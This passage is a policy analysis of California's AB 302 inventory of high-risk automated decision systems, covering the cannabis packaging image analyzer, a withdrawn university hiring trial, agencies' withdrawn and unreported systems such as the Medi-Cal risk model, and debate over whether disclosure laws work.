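The cannabis department told the California Department of Technology that it had tested the analyzer on hundreds of images and found "very comparable results" to those of its inspectors, but it gave no figures. It had done no research on the tool beyond looking at which AI products could analyze images.

Agreement with inspectors is a doubtful standard here because the inspectors' own judgments are disputed. The California State Auditor reviewed 80 products that the department had assessed after complaints or during inspections. The auditor agreed with all 43 findings that a product was attractive to children, but disagreed with 13 of the 37 findings that one was not. Staff objected to the word "punch" on one package, and a few months later other staff accepted "Tropicana Punch". The auditor acknowledged that its own view was also a judgment, not a finding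 that the 13 products broke the rules.

Suppose the department had tested the analyzer on those 80 products. A tool that flagged every package would match staff decisions 54 percent of the time. A tool that matched the auditor in every dispute would match staff decisions on 67 of the 80, or 84 percent. Someone might well call that very comparable, yet the tool would flag more than a third of the packages that staff had cleared. No one could tell whether the analyzer is stricter than the department's inspectors unless the department published the number of disagreements in each direction.

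A little evidence suggests that the analyzer is stricter than the department's staff. Lange's publication, *Cannabis Business Times*, uploaded two packages that the department had cleared and the auditor had criticized: a vape with an ice cream cone on the box and a "fruity crispy rice" bar. The analyzer flagged both as "potentially noncompliant". Because the publication picked disputed packages, the test doesn't show the usual error rate. But it leaves businesses in an odd position, since the regulator's software flagged packaging that its staff had accepted.

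A favorable result from the California Department of Cannabis Control's *Cannabis Product Image Analyzer* offers businesses little protection. The department warns in a disclaimer that users should not rely on the output, that it may change from day to day for the same image, and that the department can still take action against a package the tool found likely compliant. This undercuts the benefit the department claimed in the inventory, that businesses could learn of problems before spending money on packaging. The department could at least run the same few hundred images on different days and publish how often the answer changed.

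It is also unclear how a business can contest a result. According to the inventory entry, a business that disagrees with a decision made with the analyzer's help can email the department and ask for a staff review. But the department states in its packaging guidance that it does not review or pre-approve designs. Perhaps only businesses that already face a compliance action can ask for a staff review by email.

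The department had good reason to try software. Businesses introduced more than 110,000 new products in California's legal market in 2024, and a department official told the auditor that approving all the packaging would take at least 100 more staff. But the department had also designed a simpler tool, a sheet on which staff would score packaging from 0 to 3 on seven criteria and add up the scores. It told the auditor that it would not use the sheet unless the sheet became part of the regulations. It began using the AI model without adding it to the regulations, presumably because the prompt applies existing rules while the sheet would have added new ones.

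The scoring sheet would probably have fallen outside AB 302, because a person adding up seven ratings is not using machine learning or statistical modeling. A business would also have found it easier to understand and challenge. Whether a tool belongs in the inventory is therefore weak evidence of how hard its results are to predict.

The analyzer will soon need new testing because the packaging rules are changing. On August 31, 2026, Newsom signed AB 2249, which sets clearer standards on cartoons, candy imagery and stylized fruit, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation cracking down on cannabis ads and labels* (2026). The packaging rules take effect in 2028. *California Marijuana Businesses Should Act Now To Comply With New Packaging Rules* (Holguin, 2026) advised businesses to prepare early because printers need artwork weeks or months ahead and finished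 boxes then sit in warehouses. A business designing packaging for 2028 could get a misleading answer if the analyzer still applies the old rules.

### The hiring trial

In spring 2025, one California State University campus began developing a custom GPT, a language model with added instructions for a particular task. The tool was meant to identify job applicants who met the minimum qualifications for specific postings, and so help decide who advanced to the next stage. The university ended the trial in October 2025. The university did not name the campus.

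It is unclear from the entry whether the tool ever screened real applicants. The university called the trial a proof of concept. In its first report, the California Department of Technology described a proof of concept as isolated from the state's systems and run on "nonoperational data". If the university's trial fit that description, nobody was denied a job because of the tool. However, the university listed job applicants as the people affected, and it may have used the term more loosely.

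The Department of Technology did not explain why it listed a system that no longer existed, but the statute supports the decision because it includes systems that "have been proposed for use, development, or procurement" (Justia, *CA Govt Code § 11546.45.5*, 2024), even if they were later dropped. The campus was also developing the tool for much of the year that the inventory covers.

The trial closely resembles an example in the California Department of Technology's guidance, in which generative AI ranks job applications and an employee relies on the ranking. The university could have argued that its tool was different because minimum qualifications are a matter of fact and leave no room for discretion. That argument would be convincing for a question such as whether an applicant has a nursing license, but weaker if a posting accepted "equivalent experience", because somebody has to judge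 what is equivalent. The university instead took the safer reading and reported the tool.

Listing abandoned trials also closes a loophole that would let an agency test a tool on real people between two surveys, drop it, and never have to disclose it.

The entry does not say why the trial ended, which would be the most useful fact about it. Before other campuses build something similar, they should know whether the tool rejected qualified people or the project merely ran out of staff time. The university wrote "N/A – POC discontinued" in the space for research, although an organization usually knows most about how a tool performed when its trial ends.

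The entry lists only one category of data: names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. No tool could judge qualifications from those, so this one must also have used applications or résumés, real or invented. The only safeguard listed is "human review". If staff looked only at the applicants the tool had passed, they would never see the qualified people it had rejected.

### The seven withdrawn entries

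The transportation department, Caltrans, withdrew two of the seven systems, and five other agencies withdrew one each. A system has to meet every part of the definition to count, so an agency needs only one good reason to leave it out. Most of the agencies gave several, of varying quality:

| System | Agency | Main reason for withdrawing it | Does the withdrawal hold up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelOne Managed Detection & Response | California Institute for Regenerative Medicine | It is a cybersecurity tool | Yes |
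| Avigilon Control Center | California Science Center | The automated features are off | Yes, while they stay off |
| Legislative Bill Analysis | Department of Finance | It affects nobody materially | Probably |
| Traffic Mobility Insights | Caltrans | It informs research, not decisions about individuals | Probably, but for a different reason |
| Vulnerable Roadside Users | Caltrans | Same as above | Probably, but for a different reason |
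| Funding Portal | Department of Health Care Access and Information | It uses no AI or analytics to determine eligibility | Too little information |
| Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling | Department of Rehabilitation | It only compiles data | Too little information |

The first two are plainly right. SentinelOne watches computers for attacks. The statute excludes antivirus software and firewalls, which do much the same job, though it does not name this type of product. The institute, which funds stem cell research, did not cite that exclusion and argued instead that the tool has no simplified output. That is doubtful because security software normally classifies activity as suspicious or safe.

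The Science Center's case depends on the word "used". Its camera software may be able to recognize people or unusual behavior, but a feature that is switched off does not assist anyone's decision. The center said it had no plans to turn the features on, so they were not "proposed for use" either.

The finance department's statement is harder to check because it does not describe the software. If the tool summarizes bills, its output is ordinary text with only a remote effect on any particular person. If it recommends supporting or opposing a bill, that is a "recommendation" under the statute, and the claim that there is no simplified output would be wrong. Even then, a bill affects people only after legislators pass it and the governor signs it or lets it become law, so the withdrawal is probably correct.

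### The two traffic tools

Caltrans gave almost the same explanation for both of its systems. It wrote that they did not materially affect any natural person, that their output was not simplified, and that they informed "broad transportation research rather than individualized determinations". The Department of Technology agreed.

The California Department of Technology described the same work very differently when it nominated Caltrans for an award. Its *From Hours to Minutes* (2026) called the two platforms "production systems, not experiments". Traffic Mobility Insights, launched in August 2025, combines seven statewide data systems so that engineers can ask questions in plain English. It predicts where bottlenecks will form and can generate evacuation routes during wildfires and earthquakes.

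The nomination calls the second platform Road Safety Insights. It appears to be the same project as Vulnerable Roadside Users, because the State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project* describes the same purpose, which is to find places where pedestrians and cyclists need better protection. The software scores locations by risk and drafts reports for safety investigations, with suggested improvements. In the two weeks after its launch in November 2025, nearly 60 engineers used it to generate 560 draft reports, each of which would previously have taken 20 to 30 hours to compile.

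This is not research in any ordinary sense. The statute lists a risk score as an example of simplified output, and a suggested improvement is a recommendation. According to the nomination, staff review every output before it informs a decision, so the output does assist decisions. Caltrans wrote that Traffic Mobility Insights does not "substantially assist" human decisions, but the word "substantially" is not in the law.

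The law also does not mention "individualized determinations". It requires that a system materially affect natural persons, and a pedestrian hit at a crossing the software ranked too low is affected. The scores also include measures of equity and demographics, so a flaw in them could move safety money from one neighborhood to another. Caltrans completed a bias review before it launched the platforms, but the nomination does not include the results.

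Caltrans did not use its better argument, which was that neither tool helps make the kind of decision the statute covers. A high-risk system must help make decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect", and the statute's examples concern a person's access to things such as housing, education and health care. Choosing which crossing to rebuild does not grant or deny anyone that kind of access, so on the usual reading of such language both tools fall outside the definition. The language could also be read to include them, because an injury can matter more to someone than a denied loan.

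According to the nomination, truck permitting for California's ports uses the same data platform as Traffic Mobility Insights. A permit is a legal decision about an identifiable applicant. If the software only supplies road conditions, the withdrawal was correct. If it recommends whether to grant a permit, Caltrans should have reported that use, at least if one accepts the cannabis department's view that a decision about a business affects its owner.

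### Two withdrawals that need more explanation

The Department of Rehabilitation, which helps people with disabilities find and keep work, withdrew "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling", saying the processes use only "compilations of data", which the statute excludes. But the statute also lists "data analytics" and "statistical modeling" as methods that bring a system within the definition, and the system's name contains versions of both.

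A name is weak evidence of what a system does, and the published statement is consistent with two uses. The department may use the system to count cases and chart how many clients found jobs, which would be a compilation of data or close to one. Or the system may estimate a client's chance of finding work. If a counselor considers that estimate when deciding on services, it is a high-risk system that affects employment.

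The health department's funding portal raises a similar problem. The agency wrote that the portal uses no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". If the portal doesn't use them for anything else either, the withdrawal is right. But determining eligibility is often only the first step. An agency that cannot fund every eligible applicant also has to rank them, and the statement does not cover ranking.

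The agency also claimed that the portal materially affects no natural person. This could be true if only hospitals and other organizations apply, but it is clearly false if individuals apply for scholarships or help with student loans.

These were also the only two statements in which the agency did not mention consulting the Department of Technology before deciding. The department may have asked the right questions in its meetings with the agencies, but it did not publish the answers. Five of the seven statements, including these two, use nearly the same sentence about natural persons and simplified output. The repetition suggests that agencies worked from a template, which makes the sentence less informative about any one system.

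### Immediate decisions and longer reviews

The Department of Technology's fourth validation question may have encouraged some of these withdrawals. It asked whether a system produced a simplified output for an immediate decision, or a more complex output that fed into a longer review. This combines two separate matters, how simple the output is and how soon someone acts on it, and it leaves out the other two combinations:

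| | Staff act on it immediately | Staff review the case further |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple output** | A static risk score of 5, which bars a prisoner from a reentry program | A fraud risk level; a Turnitin percentage; a parole recommendation |
| **Longer output** | Possibly an evacuation route | A draft road safety report |

Most of the listed systems produce a simple output that staff then review, and this arrangement is not one of the question's two choices. Cannabis staff, for example, check the analyzer's output and then make the final decision on a package as a group. The static risk score's effect on the reentry programs is the only clear case of an immediate decision.

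The statute has no test based on timing. A careful review can catch errors, but the agency should describe that review in its entry as a safeguard rather than leave the system out.

The complexity of the output has a better basis in the law, which does require "simplified output". But a long document can contain a simple answer. The cannabis analyzer writes a report on each image, and the cannabis department still counted it because the report classifies the package. Caltrans's safety software also writes a report, with scores and suggested improvements, but Caltrans decided that its output was not simplified. Both agencies use generative AI in much the same way, so at least one of them, more likely Caltrans, must have misread this part of the definition.

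This will matter more as agencies adopt language models, which can easily add several pages of explanation to a recommendation. If the length of its output alone kept a system out of the inventory, an agency could avoid disclosure by having the model generate an explanation.

The Department of Technology could fix the problem by asking separately whether the output contains a score, classification or recommendation, and whether anyone considers that output when making a decision about a person. If the rehabilitation department published its answers to both, readers could probably tell whether its case modeling belongs in the inventory.

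## Systems and public bodies missing from the inventory

The second inventory names the seven withdrawn systems and gives a reason for leaving each one out, but it does not mention many other systems. Some belong to agencies that answered the survey and declared none. Others belong to courts, universities and local governments that AB 302 exempts. The inventory also omits general-purpose AI assistants, which may fall outside the definition until someone uses one to help make a decision about a person.

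In their CalMatters commentary, Copeland and Glaberson named two state systems they thought agencies should have reported. One helps determine how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people receive. The other predicts health risks for people on Medi-Cal, the state's health coverage for low-income people. The Department of Technology surveyed the agencies responsible for both, and neither declared a system.

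### How the state assesses the need for home care

In-Home Supportive Services pays for help with tasks such as bathing, cooking and shopping, so that low-income people who are elderly, blind or disabled can stay in their homes. A county social worker visits each applicant and decides how many hours of help to authorize. The state introduced the Uniformity Assessment System in 1988 to make these decisions more uniform.

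The social worker ranks how well the person manages 11 physical functions, such as dressing and eating, and three mental ones: memory, orientation and judgment. The California Welfare and Institutions Code's *Section 12309* (2011) defines the ranks:

1. The person can do the task safely alone.
2. The person needs only reminding or encouragement.
3. The person needs some help, such as physical assistance.
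4. The person needs substantial help.
5. The person cannot do the task even with help.

The social worker then turns the ranks into hours. Section 12301.2 of the California Welfare and Institutions Code requires counties to use statewide guidelines, which give a normal range of time for each rank in 12 services. The California Department of Social Services' *In-Home Supportive Services (IHSS) Assessment Clarifications and New or Updated Tools* (2017) tells social workers to choose a time in the range that fits the person's circumstances. They can go outside the range if the person needs that to stay safely at home, but they must record the reason. A person ranked 2 for a service usually gets no time for it. The rank is therefore only one factor in the hours a person gets, as Disability Rights California advises people preparing for an assessment.

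The state's case management software combines the 11 physical ranks into a "Functional Index" score between 1 and 5. The score is an average of the ranks, weighted by each function's share of the average hours of care. Preparing meals has a weight of 0.222 and laundry has a weight of 0.037, according to the California Department of Social Services' *Implementation of ABX 4 4 (Chapter 4, Statutes of 2009)* (2009).

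In the department's example, a person has rank 5 for housework, laundry and shopping, rank 4 for meals and moving around the home, rank 3 for bathing, and rank 1 for everything else:

(5 × 0.038) + (5 × 0.037) + (5 × 0.040) + (4 × 0.222) + (4 × 0.079) + (3 × 0.095) + (1 × 0.489) = 2.55

In 2009, during a budget crisis, the Legislature tried to cut off everyone with a score below 2, except people who needed constant supervision or certain medical care. The formula was badly suited to this because someone with rank 5 for one function and no other needs would score below 2. They would score 1.89 if that function was meals, which has the largest weight, and 1.51 if it was eating.

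The state expected 36,000 people to lose all their home care. Another provision would have required a rank of 4 or higher for help with chores, taking that help from 97,000 people. In 2009, federal judge Claudia Wilken blocked both changes in *V.L. v. Wagner*. She found that the state had not designed the formula to measure an individual's need for care and had never used it that way. A later order, in *V. et al v. Wagner et al*, barred the state from cutting hours based on index scores or on ranks alone.

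Copeland and Glaberson wrote that the assessment system "has led to the reduction" of home care. The courts stopped the best-documented attempt to use the score to reduce care, but a social worker can still reduce someone's hours by assigning a lower rank at a yearly reassessment. Copeland and Glaberson may have meant reductions of this kind.

### Does the definition cover the home care score?

The ranks and time guidelines probably fall outside AB 302 on their own, because a person makes the judgments and looks up the range in a table. The Functional Index score is a closer case because software calculates it, its weights come from an analysis of statewide data, and the law specifically mentions scores. *Calculated Need*, a comparison of five states' home care rules by Osman, Paul and Weil, describes such formulas as algorithms.

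The law excludes "calculators", which presumably means general tools for arithmetic. The Department of Social Services could argue that the software is a calculator, but if the exclusion covered any program that multiplies and adds, it would also cover the California Static Risk Assessment.

A better defense is that the score doesn't help anyone decide. In a 1988 letter, the California Department of Social Services wrote that workers could use the score to "compare clients and evaluate proposed need". Workers were supposed to be able to explain any proposed hours that did not fit the score. Used this way, the score clearly assists a discretionary decision. But the steps in the 2017 instructions use the ranks and guidelines, not the score, so social workers may now pay little attention to it.

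State officials still use the index to judge counties. In a March 2026 budget memo, CWDA (2026), the association of county welfare directors, objected to Governor Newsom's plan to stop paying the state's share of growth in home care hours, which would shift $233.6 million to the counties. The administration had noted that index scores were fairly stable while authorized hours rose. The association took this to imply that counties were assessing people inaccurately, and replied that counties use the tools the state requires. The dispute could put pressure on social workers to keep hours in line with scores, although it concerns funding and is not a decision about a particular person.

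The score therefore belongs in the inventory if social workers consult it when they set hours, but probably doesn't if only administrators consult it. The social workers work for counties, which are exempt, but this matters little because AB 302 covers systems that a state agency uses, develops or buys, and the state created this one and runs the software.

### The Medi-Cal risk model

The case for reporting the Medi-Cal model is much stronger. The California Department of Health Care Services (DHCS) calls it Risk Stratification, Segmentation and Tiering. DHCS's *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) explains how it sorts adults and children each month:

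1. Five machine learning models for adults and five for children estimate each person's chance of a bad outcome in the next year. They cover physical health crises, behavioral health crises, too little use of each of those two types of care, and social problems.
2. The software converts each estimate into a low, medium-rising or high risk tier.
3. The person's overall tier is the highest of the five.
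4. DHCS sends the tiers to the managed care plans that arrange most Medi-Cal members' care.

Three more models predict problems during and after pregnancy, but do not affect the overall tier.

The models for adults and children were trained on eight years of insurance claims and enrollment records covering more than 15 million people. Their most unusual feature is that they are designed to find people who get too little care. Many older risk tools look for patients whose care is expensive, so someone who never sees a doctor can appear healthy.

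DHCS reported how well the high-risk tier predicted any of the outcomes in a test on past data:

| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| People with a later bad outcome whom the model had put in the high tier | 23% | 24% |
| People in the high tier who had a bad outcome | About 57% | About 51% |

The model missed about three-quarters of the people who went on to have a bad outcome, partly because DHCS wanted no more than about 10 percent of Medi-Cal members in the high tier. If the high tier also held about 10 percent of adults, the figures imply that roughly a quarter of adults had a bad outcome, so even a perfect model could have put only about 40 percent of those adults in the high tier.

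DHCS also compared results by race, ethnicity, language, age and sex. The model met the department's fairness standard for all but one group of adults and one group of children. DHCS attributed these exceptions to how it had defined the outcomes. For example, the model did slightly worse for boys, and some of the preventive care measures for children apply only to girls. The model has no access to clinical records or to Medicare claims for people who have both Medicare and Medi-Cal.

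Starting January 1, 2027, Medi-Cal plans must use the tiers to decide whom to contact first and how often to assess people, according to DHCS's *About RSST*. The tiers must also inform care plans and help connect people to services. This fits nearly every part of the definition because machine learning produces a classification that health plan staff use in decisions about individuals. The plans are not state agencies, but DHCS developed the model, and AB 302 covers systems in development. DHCS had expert groups working on this system in 2023, before either survey.

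Priority for health care outreach should count, since the law covers decisions that "materially impact access to" health care. DHCS could argue that the effect on people is too small, because a tier doesn't determine whether someone has Medi-Cal or whether a plan will pay for an operation, and DHCS describes the model as a supplement to the plans' own tools. But a person who has stopped taking psychiatric medication may get help only if somebody calls. The corrections department reported the static risk score partly because it also affects priority, in that case for classes.

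DHCS does not seem to be hiding the model. Its technical document is more than 100 pages long and includes error rates and comparisons by race. None of the inventory's six entries for systems in use contains these. The document could supply most of an inventory entry. DHCS has not published a reason for omitting the model, but the most likely explanation is that it read the definition narrowly or thought of the model as a planning tool.

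### Medi-Cal applications, admissions and professional licenses

At an April 2026 hearing on his bill SB 1248, state senator Christopher Cabaldon mentioned two automated systems that are not in the inventory. One determines eligibility for Medi-Cal, and the other automatically admits qualified high school graduates to California State University. Cabaldon said county offices would be "completely overwhelmed" without the Medi-Cal system, as William Melhado of the Sacramento Bee reported in *In California, labor and lawmakers at odds over guardrails*.

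Decisions about benefits and admissions both affect people seriously enough to count under AB 302. But like the benefits system CalWIN, a program that only checks an applicant's income against a fixed limit probably falls outside the law, because it leaves nothing to discretion. The same goes for a program that admits everyone whose grades are above a set level.

The Medi-Cal system would count as a high-risk automated decision system if it used AI to judge whether documents were genuine or to recommend a denial. The California Department of Technology treats AI that helps staff approve or deny benefits as a standard example of a high-risk system. Matching reported income against other records might also qualify as data analytics, a term the law does not define. The inventory has no description of the system that would settle whether it qualifies.

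The evidence on licenses is weaker. Melhado's article mentioned faster certification of nurses and teachers but did not name a tool for either. According to GovTech, SB 1248 would have restricted automated systems in professional licensing and credentialing, so Melhado's article may have been describing what the bill would cover rather than software already in use.

Under AB 302, a tool that recommended rejecting applicants could be reportable if used for nurses but exempt if used for teachers. The law expressly covers licensing boards under the Department of Consumer Affairs, including the nursing board, which answered the first survey and declared no systems in either survey. The Commission on Teacher Credentialing is on neither survey list, presumably because the law exempts most boards and commissions.

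### Public bodies outside the law

The courts are the most important exemption. CalMatters reported in June 2026 that most of the state's roughly 60 courts have adopted policies on generative AI. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI "clerk" that drafts orders and writes research memos. A draft order that grants or denies a request amounts to a recommendation to the judge, so the tool would probably qualify as high-risk if AB 302 applied to courts. If an administrative law judge at a state agency used the same tool, its disclosure would depend on the agency reporting it.

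The University of California is exempt from the inventory, but California State University is not, though students at both face similar decisions about grades and cheating. A University of California campus that uses Proctorio or Turnitin's AI detector does not have to report it.

Local governments and school districts are exempt too, and they make many of the decisions that most directly affect people. CalMatters noted that local governments often use AI in policing and criminal justice, and that teachers use it to grade papers. An AI grade is a score that affects education, so it is missing from the inventory mainly because of the exemption. The exemption matters less for the State Bar, which licenses lawyers. Its use of AI to write exam questions caused a controversy in 2025, but writing questions does not score or classify anyone.

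### Covered California and the state insurance fund

According to CalMatters, Covered California, the health insurance marketplace, had no duty to report. But the California Department of Technology's second report lists it among the agencies "required by statute to respond".

The disagreement probably comes from the exemption for boards, which depends on whether the Governor or the Legislature appoints the members. The Governor and legislative leaders appoint four of the five members of Covered California's governing board, and the state's health secretary holds the fifth seat automatically. CalMatters' reading is therefore reasonable. But one could argue that the marketplace is a state office that happens to have a board, or that the automatic seat takes it outside the definition.

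The Department of Technology's list does not settle whether Covered California is legally required to report, because it also includes bodies that appear to be exempt boards, such as the Coastal Commission. In practice, the department expects Covered California to respond, and it has, so its lack of entries means that it declared no high-risk systems. CalMatters reported that Covered California uses generative AI, but that alone does not make a system high-risk.

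The State Compensation Insurance Fund, which sells workers' compensation insurance, appears to have a clearer exemption. The provision it cited exempts it from Chapter 5.6 of the California Government Code, which contains the section AB 302 added. The fund therefore doesn't have to tell the public whether it uses software to help decide which injured workers' claims to investigate.

### Poppy, the governor's pilots and ChatGPT

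CalMatters also listed several generative AI projects that the second inventory leaves out. The best known is Poppy, an assistant for state employees that uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to draft documents, research policy and build custom AI tools. Staff at 67 departments gave feedback during the pilot, and the state planned to begin a statewide rollout in July 2026. Other pilots backed by the governor's office help businesses file taxes and support state employees who work on homelessness. California State University's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT is missing too.

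CalMatters did not claim that the law required agencies to report all of these. AB 302 applies to a system that issues "simplified output" and that someone uses in a decision about a person. Poppy can write almost anything, and most of it, such as a memo or a meeting summary, has no such use. The same assistant can become a high-risk system when an employee gives it a different task:

| Task | Does it make the assistant a high-risk system? |
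|---|---|
| Draft a letter about a decision staff have already made | No |
| Summarize state policy on homelessness | Probably not |
| Summarize a person's file for an employee deciding on benefits | Unclear; a summary can favor one answer without recommending it |
| Rank applicants for a job | Yes |
| Suggest a final grade for a student | Yes |

California State University has already taken this approach, reporting the custom GPT from the hiring trial but not its general ChatGPT contract. That distinction seems right, because readers would learn little about which decisions the software affects from a list of every chatbot license.

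Such uses are hard to detect because the technology managers who answer the survey don't see what each employee types into a program. An employee with Poppy can rank a stack of applications in a few minutes without buying anything or asking for approval. Poppy also lets employees build their own tools, so a supervisor could create a crude scoring system without the technology office knowing. Agencies would have to ask their staff directly, as CSU Bakersfield does, or prohibit such uses and check that people comply.

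The pilots also have to be judged case by case. In April, Cabaldon mentioned an AI assistant that helps call center staff at the California Department of Tax and Fee Administration answer taxpayers' questions. The assistant is probably exempt if it only finds the relevant rule, but it starts to resemble a high-risk system if it recommends how much a particular caller owes.

CalMatters reported in 2025 that the state was adopting AI to speed up rebuilding after the Los Angeles wildfires. Software that officials use to check whether a house design meets the building code could affect access to housing. But if a city or county issues the permit, its use of the software would be exempt, and the state would have to report the system only if a state agency had developed, bought or used it.

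### Whether tax systems count

The Department of Technology has said that the six impact areas leave out "tax-related" systems, so an agency might not report software that selects tax returns for audit or flags refunds as fraudulent.

The law introduces the six fields with the word "including", which California courts usually read as introducing examples. The argument for a closed list is that lawmakers chose six specific fields and could easily have added taxes. The department also refers to "the six material impact categories", as if there were no others. A narrower argument is that other decisions must at least resemble the examples, and a tax audit does not obviously resemble a decision about housing or credit. But a tax bill has a legal effect, so it shouldn't need to resemble them.

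The department's practice supports the broader reading. It asked agencies about areas "such as, but not limited to" the six, accepted unemployment insurance as an additional area, and added "regulatory compliance" for future systems. It would have no reason to do this if only the six areas counted. Even the tax remark refers to areas that "high-risk ADS" might affect, which implies that a tax system can be high-risk without falling in one of the six areas.

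The bill's history also suggests that systems are missing from the inventory. Ward, the bill's author, gave fraud detection in tax filings as an example of state automation, and Senate Judiciary Committee staff described automated systems as tools for deciding insurance eligibility and delivering government services, neither of which is on the list.

A system that scores tax returns should therefore be in the inventory if staff use the score to decide whom to audit or whose refund to hold, at least when the taxpayer is a person. The Franchise Tax Board, which collects California's income tax, declared no systems in either survey. The department's remark makes it impossible to tell whether the board has no such software or thought that taxes didn't count.

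## Whether disclosure is enough: critics, proposed laws and other inventories

AB 302 requires only disclosure, so even a complete inventory would not have stopped an agency from using a bad system. In July 2026 Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson argued in their CalMatters commentary that a law of this kind was destined to fail. Two bills considered that year would have gone further, but neither became law.

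### The argument that disclosure fails

Copeland and Glaberson's argument rests on four premises:

1. Agencies report on themselves, and they also decide which of their tools count as high-risk.
2. Nobody verifies what they report.
3. Nothing happens to an agency that answers wrongly.
4. An inventory takes the use of these systems for granted and makes them seem a normal part of government.

The first three points accurately describe California's surveys. They are a weaker argument against disclosure laws in general, because AB 302 did not require the Department of Technology to accept every answer. Only the lack of a penalty was entirely the Legislature's doing.

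Copeland and Glaberson use New York City to show that the problem is wider. The city's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act was supposed to show the public which surveillance tools the police use. They write that the police department's inspector general and outside groups have shown that the police exploit loopholes and describe their tools too vaguely for real oversight.

The New York example supports only part of the argument. New Yorkers know about the vague descriptions partly because an inspector general examined them. California assigned no one to do such a review, so the example is as much a reason to add an auditor to a disclosure law as to abandon disclosure.

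The commentary also criticizes local laws that require police to disclose their surveillance technology, because police can describe it in favorable terms. It quotes the law professor Ryan Calo's warning that policymakers "fixate on" whichever version of a technology its supporters show them. The criticism fits California, where agencies wrote their own inventory entries. The corrections department cited an evaluation of its parole violation tool without mentioning that the results were disappointing. A legislator who read only the inventory would probably think better of these systems than the evidence justifies.

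Copeland and Glaberson consider the fourth premise the most fundamental. In their view, regulating through transparency means accepting that agencies may adopt these systems and then building "expensive public bureaucracies" around them. There is little sign of this in California, where AB 302 came with no new money and the prisons had used COMPAS for years before anyone listed it. An agency could more plausibly cite its inventory entry as proof of oversight when critics ask for limits, but no California agency is known to have done so.

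They call AB 302 "an interesting, if failed, experiment" and urge lawmakers to protect people from high-risk systems, but do not propose a specific rule.

### What a public list is good for

In January 2026, state senator Christopher Cabaldon sought to extend the inventory to 2032. He argued that high-risk systems were about to spread across state government, so "the Legislature has a fundamental responsibility to maintain rigorous oversight" (quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 719). He was wrong about the timing, since agencies had been using such systems for years.

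Cabaldon had also considered a smaller inventory. An earlier version of SB 719, kept in CalMatters' bill database, would have exempted systems that only verify eligibility for social services, as long as staff reviewed every negative result. The exemption would have encouraged human review, but it would also have let agencies keep these systems from public view by claiming to do such reviews.

Legislative staff have cited a broader defense of disclosure from the Open Government Partnership, an international group that promotes transparency. The group says evidence shows that more transparent algorithms can reduce bias and increase trust in government. One of its examples is a Dutch welfare fraud algorithm that investigators found to discriminate by ethnicity and gender. But those investigators, journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired*, had obtained the scoring model itself from the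 city of Rotterdam. California's entries list types of data, which is not enough for a similar test.

A better argument for California's inventory is that it forces the state to give answers that outsiders can disprove. The first report's count of zero was wrong, but CalMatters could compare that official figure with the tools agencies were known to use. The second inventory disclosed details worth challenging, such as the corrections department's statement that it cannot change an automated risk score.

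The inventory can also help people use rights they already have. California's Information Practices Act of 1977 lets people ask whether a state agency keeps records about them, inspect those records and request corrections. A claimant might never think to ask for their record until they learn from the inventory that the employment department scores claims for fraud. The department might still refuse the request to protect its fraud investigations.

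This defense depends on the information arriving in time to be useful, and in 2026 it did not. *SB 1248* (2026), the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's March analysis of Cabaldon's bill to limit state use of automated decisions, relied on the first report's count of zero systems, as did the privacy committee's April analysis. Senators shelved the bill on May 14, four weeks before the Department of Technology released a list of six systems in use.

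### What has worked elsewhere

The US government has the largest comparable inventory. An executive order in December 2020 required federal agencies to list their uses of AI each year, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 had given complete information on every use, while the other 15 inventories had gaps or errors. Two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI.

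The White House budget office tightened the rules on federal agencies' use of AI in March 2024. Agencies had to identify uses that affected people's rights or safety and add minimum safeguards, such as testing and impact assessments. They had to stop using any system that lacked these safeguards by the December deadline, unless they had an extension or waiver. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, up from about 710 the year before, and agencies classed 227 as affecting rights or safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced these rules but kept the yearly inventory and required safeguards for "high-impact" AI.

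Agencies were also using more AI, so the increase does not prove that they became more honest. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office studied 11 agencies whose reported uses had grown from 571 to 1,110 in a year. Reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282, while all other uses rose from 539 to 828, or by 54 percent. Older kinds of AI probably did not spread that quickly in one year, so better reporting probably explains part of the increase.

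Britain required departments to disclose their algorithms but put little pressure on them to comply. Its central register of algorithms was voluntary at first, and in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory for central departments. In November 2024, *The Guardian* reported that no department had added an entry since the announcement. By January 2025 the register had 33 entries, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The newspaper story may have led departments to publish sooner, although some must already have been preparing their entries. The register was probably still far from complete, because more than a third of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in 2023 were already using AI.

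| Inventory | Systems or uses listed | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| California, first | 0 | Journalists and researchers |
| California, second | 6 in use | The Department of Technology, for declared systems only |
| US federal agencies, 2024 | More than 1,700, of which 227 affect rights or safety | Congress's auditor has reviewed earlier inventories |
| British central register, January 2025 | 33 | Parliament and the press |

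The federal inventory includes routine office tools, so its 227 sensitive uses are a better comparison with California's six than its full total. The federal government is also much larger than the state's.

Two California cities have tried other methods. San José asks companies to fill out a fact sheet about an AI product when the city is considering buying it. Companies have a reason to answer then because they want the contract, but purchasing records don't include software that staff build themselves or get for free. San Francisco passed an ordinance in December 2024 that requires a public inventory of AI across city departments.

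A legal duty to report was not enough in California or Britain. Both lists grew after unfavorable press coverage, which suggests that publicity helps, but reporters tend to cover systems they already know about. The federal government combined detailed instructions with an outside auditor and the penalty of losing the system. Its list had the largest increase, although it is impossible to say which of the three measures mattered most.

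### SB 1248: human review before a refusal

Cabaldon introduced SB 1248 in February 2026. It would have applied when a state agency used an automated decision system for "services", a term that covered public benefits, other assistance and professional licenses. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1248* (2026) describes its main rules:

- The system's output could be only one of the factors that staff considered.
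- An agency could not refuse a benefit or license solely because of an output.
- A person had to review any output that suggested a refusal before the agency acted on it.
- The agency had to verify accuracy, monitor for bias and periodically check the quality of the outputs or a representative sample of them.
- If a system was material to a decision, the agency had to provide a way to "document or disclose" that it had used the system.

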